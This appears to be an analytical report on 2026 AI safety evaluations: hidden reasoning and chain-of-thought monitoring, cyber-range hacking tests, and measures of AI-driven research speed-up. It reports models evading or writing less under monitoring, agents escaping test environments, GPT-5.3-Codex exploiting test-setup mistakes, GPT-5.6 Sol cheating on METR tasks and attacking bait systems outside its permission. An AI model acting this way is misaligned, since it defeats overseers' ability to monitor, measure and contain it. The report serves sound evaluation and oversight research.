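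To find out which figure was more appropriate, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors, keeping only the tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3 per cent. The model still did as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens in answers to 800 users' prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85 per cent of these tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near the same position in the final text, so the vectors mostly contained guesses about that text.

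This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on a hidden code for ordinary work. But up to 15 per cent of the tokens remained unexplained in the early revisions, and average test scores would hardly change if the model used the hidden channel only occasionally. A developer wanting more assurance could run the model only with the reduced vectors, so that the discarded information could not carry a plan.

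A monitor would have to read the drafts as well as the finished text. In one experiment, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it, so the finished text did not show a digit that the calculation needed.

DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on standard tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's written output. Engels and colleagues think this may be partly because its answers spanned many blocks, and the model reasons from one block to the next in ordinary text. They warn that heavy training with rewards, or a different design, could make a future model's vectors much harder to interpret.

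### A fixed rule for what is readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let whoever does the calculation choose which points count as readable, and suggest ways to test that choice. One test is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what it has written. Another is to paraphrase the chain of thought and have the model continue from the new version. If its performance falls, it may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words.

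A developer can run these tests only once the model exists, and might be tempted to interpret unclear results in its own favour. Redwood Research therefore proposed a fixed rule, which it first published in September 2026 and set out in the November paper by Sheffield and colleagues. A point counts as readable if three conditions hold:

- The model learned to produce output there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
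- Nobody has since added other kinds of output, such as hidden vectors or invented symbols.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for something else.

Developers can apply this rule before training, using the planned design and training method. That prevents some wishful thinking, but the rule can be wrong in both directions. It classes DiffusionGemma as a deep model because of its vectors, despite the evidence that they mostly contain guesses about words, which is a conservative error. It also treats a chain of thought as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish, which is not conservative. Sheffield and colleagues accept the second error because they want a measure that developers can calculate in advance, and they recommend testing separately how easy a model is to monitor.

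The count can also overstate a model's depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears unusually deep because each of its 61 layers runs a small 100-step calculation twice, which adds 12,200 steps in total. But each calculation works on just 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't contain any planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, and suggest that a developer could explain such a case without revealing much about the model's design.

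They find that depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use among models with public files. If spending on training computation follows its past trend, depth would grow by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. A developer could double depth at once by looping through the stack of layers twice.

### Testing models without written steps

Depth limits how long a hidden chain can be, but not what a model can achieve within it. Researchers measure the latter by making models answer without writing out any working. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, estimated the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve this way. He expressed difficulty as the time a person would need, like METR's time horizons, but he had an AI model estimate those times instead of timing people. If every estimate were twice the true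 time, his result would also be twice as long as it should be, but the rate of improvement from one model to the next would be unaffected. Later work that Engels and colleagues cite also finds that recent leading models can do longer tasks without writing out their reasoning.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared three small models with and without written steps, using 800 questions from each of several tests. Some of the results, in per cent of answers correct, were as follows:

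| Model | Layers | School word problems: without, with | Harder mathematics: without, with | Exam questions in many subjects: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.8, 73.6 | 4.7, 63.3 | 68.8, 71.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 23.1, 91.1 | 16.8, 84.3 | 74.1, 78.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 39.9, 93.8 | 31.9, 87.3 | 82.0, 84.4 |

Writing out steps raised accuracy greatly in mathematics but very little on exam questions, many of which need only a remembered fact. Accuracy fell as problems needed more steps in a row when models did not write the steps out, but stayed roughly level when they did. This is what one would expect if long calculations have to go through the text. The test did not fully rule out written steps, because models could still write up to 32 tokens (64 for the harder mathematics). All three models are also old and small.

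The results also show that greater depth doesn't guarantee greater ability. Llama has 32 layers and the smaller Qwen model has 28. The other terms in Redwood's approximation are the same for both, so by that measure Llama is about 14 per cent deeper. Yet Llama solved far fewer problems without written steps, presumably because the two companies trained their models differently. The largest model solved 40 per cent of the school problems without written steps, even though those problems take two to eight steps.

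A model can also get better at hidden reasoning while its depth stays the same. Developers can train it to do in a single pass what previously took several written steps. Some models also do better at mathematics when they can produce filler tokens before answering, which let the model do more computation in parallel but don't lengthen the hidden chain of reasoning. A model might also compare many short plans at once, or recall a plan it saw in training.

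It would help if a theorem said which problems are too long for a model of a given depth. Kurtulush examined one from 2024, by Chen and colleagues, about tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before. It shows that a transformer with L layers must fail at a certain task of L steps, unless it writes them down, if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Here H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that use information from earlier tokens), d is how many numbers each head handles, p is the number of bits in each of those numbers, and n is the length of the prompt. For the smaller Qwen model, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. For the theorem to apply, the prompt would have to be so long that its length would have more than 10³⁴ digits. Kurtulush's prompts had hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the theorem doesn't rule out anything a real model might do.

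Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite similar results about planning. These also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't show what a model with a depth of 4,490 is unable to do. The belief that shallow models can't plan a sabotage campaign without writing it down therefore rests on experiments, which have the weaknesses of any test of ability. Sheffield and colleagues say it is unclear whether models perform as well as they can when they have to answer at once, and training them to do so might teach them new skills.

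### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that part of OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. According to Hashim, Greenblatt said that this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

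OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning remained legible. He also said that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, its 2023 model. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report on how far people can monitor their models' reasoning.

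Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. That increase in depth would equal several years of normal growth, but it would be far smaller than the jump to a model that reasons entirely in hidden vectors.

Astra was nevertheless much harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports results from more than 13,000 tasks in which OpenAI told models to change how they wrote their reasoning. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5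 Thinking. A model with this much control over its chain of thought may be able to omit revealing passages.

When OpenAI told Astra that it was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks it wrote no reasoning and only used its tools. This is consistent with the depth bound, because each command and each reply from the computer is text, so a model can get through a long attack with only a short stretch of hidden calculation before each command. The bound implies that a long plan has to include readable steps, but those steps may be the model's actions, which a monitor that reads only the chain of thought will miss.

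OpenAI says it found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is what the depth argument would predict. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, and overall Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

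Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the decline comes from the model's design. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible but unproven cause. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to design. If he is right, a developer could keep its models shallow and still lose much of the value of reading their reasoning.

### What a developer can stop assuming

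If a model is an ordinary transformer that reasons in words, its developer can assume that any plan too long for one pass through the layers leaves a trace in the chain of thought, the commands or the stored notes. This replaces the more conservative assumption that the model could plan at any length without leaving a trace. The developer still has to allow for schemes short enough to fit in one pass, and for text that doesn't mean what it appears to mean, since transformers can in theory hide undetectable messages in text.

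In experiments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, models found it hard to evade a monitor on tasks they could do well only by writing out their reasoning. This result may not hold for later models, so a developer could repeat such experiments with each new one. Astra's control over its own reasoning suggests that it might be better at evading a monitor than earlier models.

Outsiders need a way to check the claim about depth, but companies usually keep their designs secret. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method to measure both. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 takes this form, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design either, so outsiders can't calculate the model's depth from it. An inspector with confidential access to the design could calculate the depth without running the model.

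A developer can also calculate the depth before training begins, so it can act on the result earlier than with most tests. If a planned design would allow long hidden chains of reasoning, the developer can still choose another design.

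## Hacking ability: when better tests confirmed the cautious assumption

Evaluators can test hacking more directly than they can test hidden reasoning, because they can have a model attack a simulated computer network and see whether it gets in. These tests became more realistic during 2026, which led evaluators to raise their estimates of the danger, most clearly for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, which can slow research as well as sales. A model is rated High for hacking if it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a "reasonably hardened" target. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems,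 or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

### February: a precaution for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this coding model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. Anthropic had been in the same position with Claude Opus 4 and biology.

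OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills. It chose a test for each skill:

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | No material difference | No material difference |
| Consistency | Flaws in real web applications | 87 per cent | 90 per cent |
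| Carrying out a whole attack | 15 simulated networks | 8 solved | 12 solved |

OpenAI considers success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so a model that fails any one of them does not get the rating. Each extra test is therefore another chance to miss a dangerous model. OpenAI partly offset this risk in the network test by counting a network as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would do that more than half the time.

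OpenAI had not rated GPT-5.2-Codex High because the model lacked consistency. The two models scored only three percentage points apart on the consistency test, a difference of about three attempts out of 102. The new model improved more clearly on the simulated networks, but it still failed the one that required it to evade an intrusion detection system. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the new model succeeded at 86 per cent of simulated network attacks, up from 68 per cent for its predecessor, but solved nothing on a test of longer attacks with realistic constraints.

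OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful to distinguish a precaution from a finding when he called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

The precaution seems to have caused users little inconvenience. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent suspicious requests to a less capable model, and the company expected this to affect a very small share of traffic. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity.

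### From puzzles to simulated networks

In the hacking puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. This tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to choose a route through a network, keep track of what has worked and recover from mistakes. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, says AISI began building its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because public puzzles were too simple and rarely included defenders' monitoring.

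One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

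Counting steps gave a warning that a pass/fail score would have missed. Opus 4.6 never took over the network, but it got halfway, and another model finished within about two months of Opus 4.6's release.

GPT-5.3-Codex did not finish the range either, although only five of its attempts had the full computing budget. The simulated company was weakly defended and the High threshold concerns harder targets, so this result suggests that OpenAI's precaution in February may have been premature. But five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 per cent, and the model could also have reached High by finding flaws.

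AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. That increase is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the nine successes were spread at random across the 20 attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur 37 per cent of the time. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, and Mythos Preview had got stuck on it in April. A developer that had relaxed its safeguards because of that failure would have had to restore them a month later.

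AISI also tracks models' time horizon, the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend.

Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, so the test could no longer measure the full extent of its ability. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limited results understate what they can do. This is reasonable for measuring a trend, but a developer choosing safeguards should use the results without the limit, because attackers can pay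 for more tokens.

### August and September: the Critical rating for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It based this on preliminary test results from the previous few days and on experts' assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and continued testing.

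On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and by then it had specific results to support the rating. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

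The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and these published examples cover fewer than that wording suggests, so OpenAI still had to judge whether they were representative. But the successes were genuine, so they showed that the model had the ability on those systems, whereas passing every test in February had only left open whether it had the ability.

The caution delayed parts of Astra's development and its release by several weeks, though not all of the delay was due to the rating. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August.

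Users also lost some access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI expected its safeguards to disrupt users' work more than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might stop legitimate tasks, even some with no obvious connection to security. It hasn't published how often this happens, so nobody outside the company can compare the disruption with the harm that the safeguards prevent.

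Such restrictions also become less useful over time. On AISI's hacking tests, a model whose files anyone can download trailed the leading models by four to seven months. Defenders who get early access to Astra may have only about that long to fix flaws before attackers have a similar model.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported its most demanding test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range had stronger security than earlier ones and, unlike them, no weaknesses planted for the models to find. The models had to obtain an administrator's credential from a fictional company's research network without hints.

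GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and a fault in AISI's equipment ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. From GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, AISI could be 95 per cent confident that the model would break into this particular network at least 78 per cent of the time.

The range had taken five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, but they were still too low. Under the EU's code of practice, a company with a similar record of underestimating its models would have a reason to widen its safety margin.

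CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, describes the result as support for OpenAI's Critical rating. It is useful support, because it comes from outside the company and concerns the second route to Critical, a new attack on a hardened target from a general goal. But the simulation differed from a real attack in several ways:

| Difference | Likely effect on the result |
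|---|---|
| No security team watching or responding | Overstates the danger |
| A setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start | Overstates the danger |
| AISI turned off an important Windows protection for technical reasons | Overstates the danger |
| Security was better than in many real companies | Understates the danger |
| The models had limited budgets and no human guidance | Understates the danger |
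| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Unclear |

The setup error matters most for interpreting the result. AISI had intended the models to start outside the protected systems, so the test does not show whether they could have got in from there. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct this and test the models starting both outside and inside the network.

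The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings a "conservative estimate" and a floor, meaning that the models could probably do more than it had seen. The result is convincing as a floor on what the models can do against a network with no human defenders, but it is not a floor on what they could do to a company that has defenders.

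The result also gave officials evidence they could act on. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the range's design, could cite a demonstrated break-in when it told organisations to reassess their risks. By contrast, Anthropic had struggled to persuade outsiders with biology tests that only failed to rule out a danger.

### Why hacking is easier to measure than help with biology

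A computer can grade a hacking attempt by checking whether the model submitted the right flag or credential. In biology, experts have to grade a plan, or laboratory staff have to examine what a participant made.

Runs are also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168 and the median time as 15.4 hours. At that price, 12 runs cost about $2,000. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks and did not settle the question. AISI can repeat its test whenever a new model appears, though it may need to build a harder range if every new model succeeds.

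Evaluators can legally break into a network they own, whereas in biology they have to use harmless stand-ins. Hacking evaluations can even use a working system. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used models to search their own research platform for security mistakes.

The model also attacks a network itself by typing commands, whereas novices in the laboratory trial had to carry out its advice by hand. The model's success doesn't depend on anyone else's skill, so the test resembles the real activity much more closely.

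These advantages help most when the model succeeds. As with any other ability, a model that fails a range might be sandbagging or might need better tools. If Astra had failed Zero Energy, AISI could not have concluded that hardened networks were safe from it.

### What simulations can't yet show

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines, but still had nobody to investigate an alert or shut the intruder out.

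How much defenders reduce an attacker's chance of success depends on how often its actions alert them, which neither range measured. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting a team that then stops it. The attacker would get through unnoticed 72 per cent of the time. That falls to 19 per cent if the chance is 5 per cent per step, and to 3 per cent if it is 10 per cent. A model that always succeeds in an undefended simulation could have any of these success rates against a real company.

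Defenders can also make repeated attempts less useful. Against an undefended network, a model that usually fails can keep trying until it succeeds. In a real company, the first failed attempt might lead the security team to close the route the next one needed.

Evaluators can add automated defences to a range, and AISI plans to. A security team that knows its own network is harder to reproduce, and so is the confusion of an understaffed one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

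Records of real attacks can fill part of the gap. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that organisations told the NCSC of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. This is worrying, but the count may also have risen because victims had become more alert to AI, and it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

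AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards against hacking disabled, so the result shows what someone might do with a stolen or unguarded model. An ordinary user would have to get past the safeguards first. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with prohibited hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The 8.5 per cent that Astra did not refuse would still matter to a persistent attacker, although OpenAI has other safeguards that may stop some of those requests or lead the company to close the attacker's account.

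### Relying on test conditions

During tests in 2026, AI agents reached real systems outside the test, including Hugging Face's. So even when evaluators intend a simulation to be isolated, they need to assume that a capable model may get out and cause harm, and to secure the test accordingly.

Evaluators also can't assume that a model has solved the problem they set. In two of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited mistakes in the test setup. After OpenAI fixed the mistakes, the model solved one network in the intended way but failed the other. OpenAI could correct the score only because it had examined how the model succeeded.

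A model's good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than its success at hacking. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and, as bait, surrounding systems they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but it may have recognised the bait, and OpenAI points out that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions.

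Better containment will make hacking tests slower and more expensive. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet and monitored the models separately. OpenAI has said it will give outside testers recommended security controls for its riskier evaluations. A small organisation that can afford $168 for a run may not have the money for the staff and equipment to conduct it safely.

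## Speeding up AI research: when the tests run out before the question is settled

When models solve AISI's simulated networks, the institute can build harder ones. Evaluators have found it much more difficult to replace their tests of whether models can speed up AI research. Companies watch for this ability because faster progress would leave less time to prepare safeguards for each new model. A model that did much of the research would also have many opportunities to sabotage it.

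Anthropic sets its threshold at a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by AI itself. In February 2026 its policy described this as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in the overall abilities of AI models, not the productivity of researchers. The two can differ a lot, because a researcher who works twice as fast still has to wait for computers to run the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent.

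A company has no comparison group for such a measurement, since it can't run a second copy of itself without AI. If its progress speeds up, the cause may be more money rather than AI. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff numbers at leading AI companies were growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips more than threefold. Research projects are also long, so a speedup takes time to detect. If the pace doubled today, the company would be only three months ahead of its old schedule after three months, and one unusually good model could produce the same lead. The company also judges the result itself, from records that outsiders can't see.

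### From task tests to staff judgement

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold that seemed easier to test, which was whether a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic gave models tasks such as training a language model and writing a compiler. Like the quick biology tests, these tasks could only help to rule the ability out. A model that failed them could hardly replace a researcher, but one that passed might still be unable to keep a project on course for several weeks.

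Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached the limits that Anthropic had set for ruling out that a model could fully automate an entry-level job. Anthropic therefore also asked 18 employees among the model's heaviest users, and none thought it could do so. The company expected the model to struggle with investigating problems, working with colleagues and staying coherent over several weeks. But it thought that models with very good scaffolding might not be far from the threshold, and said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder.

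In February 2026 Anthropic repeated this warning for Claude Opus 4.6 and said that its assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". By then models had reached the top of most of its tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer to the main question was a chance of less than 50 per cent that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. An employee who put the chance at 40 per cent and one who put it at 0.1 per cent had to give the same answer.
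- Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or thought less of the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly.
- The survey told employees that it would help decide whether to rule the ability out, and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

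METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that progress might speed up enormously if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, even if no model could fully replace a researcher. Anthropic's newer threshold partly answers this objection because it directly concerns the pace of progress.

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from public use. thezvi also agreed with the release but expected Anthropic's process to become unreliable by the time of Opus 5.

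Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and judged that the model was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers and had not crossed the threshold for acceleration. It described the model's research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. Such comparisons save a lot of testing, but if Anthropic had underestimated Mythos 5, it would probably have underestimated Opus 5 too.

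### Sabotage risk reports

Under the older policy, a model that passed the threshold needed a level of security that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.5. It also needed a written argument that it was aligned (pursuing the goals its developers intend) or monitored well enough not to pose an unacceptable risk. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such an argument, called a sabotage risk report, for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This would let it comply with its policy without having to decide borderline cases.

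This is a conservative assumption that adds unusually little burden. Anthropic already had the security in place and had written one such report, for Claude Opus 4. Writing a report takes staff time, but it doesn't block any user's request.

The reports cover ways a model might do harm on its own initiative. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discusses sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments. A separate part deals with risks from automated research, since even a perfectly loyal model could speed up progress too much.

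Under this assumption, Anthropic doesn't have to prove that a model is incapable, but it does have to show that the model is unlikely to misbehave or that monitors would catch the misbehavior. Some of the evidence comes from the company's own monitoring. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. These figures show that the monitor intervenes, but not how many harmful actions it misses.

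Evidence about behaviour can also weaken after a report appears. In September, Anthropic referred to increased uncertainty in its latest risk report after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Outside evaluators have relied on METR's time horizon, which compares models with people on tasks of different lengths. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR records how often a model completes each task and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50 per cent success rate.

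A suitable curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Suppose b is 1 and a model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is then four hours. This doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The hours are a person's, and the model may need far fewer.

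The time-horizon measure was informative while models failed most of the long tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than a working day, so the result supported METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones.

The estimate becomes unstable when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because METR then has to extend the curve beyond its data. With b still at 1, the time horizon is t × p/(1 − p). A model that completes 90 per cent of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of 144 hours. At 95 per cent, the horizon is 304 hours, so one more success in 20 more than doubles the estimate. Claude Mythos Preview reached this range in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that the model could work for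 "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

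| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The middle range extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

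METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is reasonable for comparing models, since a user who needs working software has no use for a trick that fools the tests. It is less suitable for ruling out a danger, because a model that cheats may also have been able to do the task properly. A conservative evaluator would count the cheating as success, but that credits the model with work it never did, so neither result is much use for deciding on safeguards.

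METR instead relied on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The conclusion is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence on this question. An evaluator who looks for a sudden acceleration but assumes that progress has continued at its usual rate is partly assuming that no acceleration has happened.

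METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect, because it was open enough for people to notice. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A developer that replaces evidence about ability with evidence about behaviour will also have difficulty telling good behaviour from hidden misbehaviour.

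### Evidence from inside the companies

Public tests can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, Anthropic argues, so evidence has to come from the companies themselves. The available measures answer different questions:

| Measure | Result | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research work that Claude "leads" | 26 per cent in August 2026, under 1 per cent in February | How quickly a company is handing work to AI | How much faster the research goes |
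| Merged code written by Claude | More than 80 per cent | Who writes the code | Whether writing code was the bottleneck |
| Speed-up reported by staff | About fourfold at Anthropic | Whether staff find AI more useful than before | The true size of the gain |
| Randomised trial of developers | Lower productivity with early-2025 AI | Whether AI caused the difference | Newer models and whole research projects |
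| Economic model | 9 per cent gain per step, 15 per cent needed | Which quantities are worth measuring | Whether rough inputs have changed the answer |

Anthropic published the first of these figures in September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and organised them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation from 0 to 5. Level 4 means that Claude "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at level 5, where it needs no human help.

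Some of the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months may come from staff becoming more willing to delegate. The index doesn't measure how much time they saved. If tasks led by Claude took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). But AI helps with most of the other work too, so the real figure could be higher. Claude's ratings of its own work also need an outside check. Outsiders could compare companies more easily if the companies all rated the same tasks. Epoch AI, whose scale Anthropic used, has published a first list of more than sixty tasks.

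The code figure has a similar weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law: the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the share of the total time that part takes. If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project, a model that wrote it instantly would make the project only 1.67 times as fast, and less if people then had more code to check.

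Staff can report their own speed-up, but their estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite both the fourfold gain at Anthropic and a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They find the size of these gains hard to interpret, but think the upward trend is clear.

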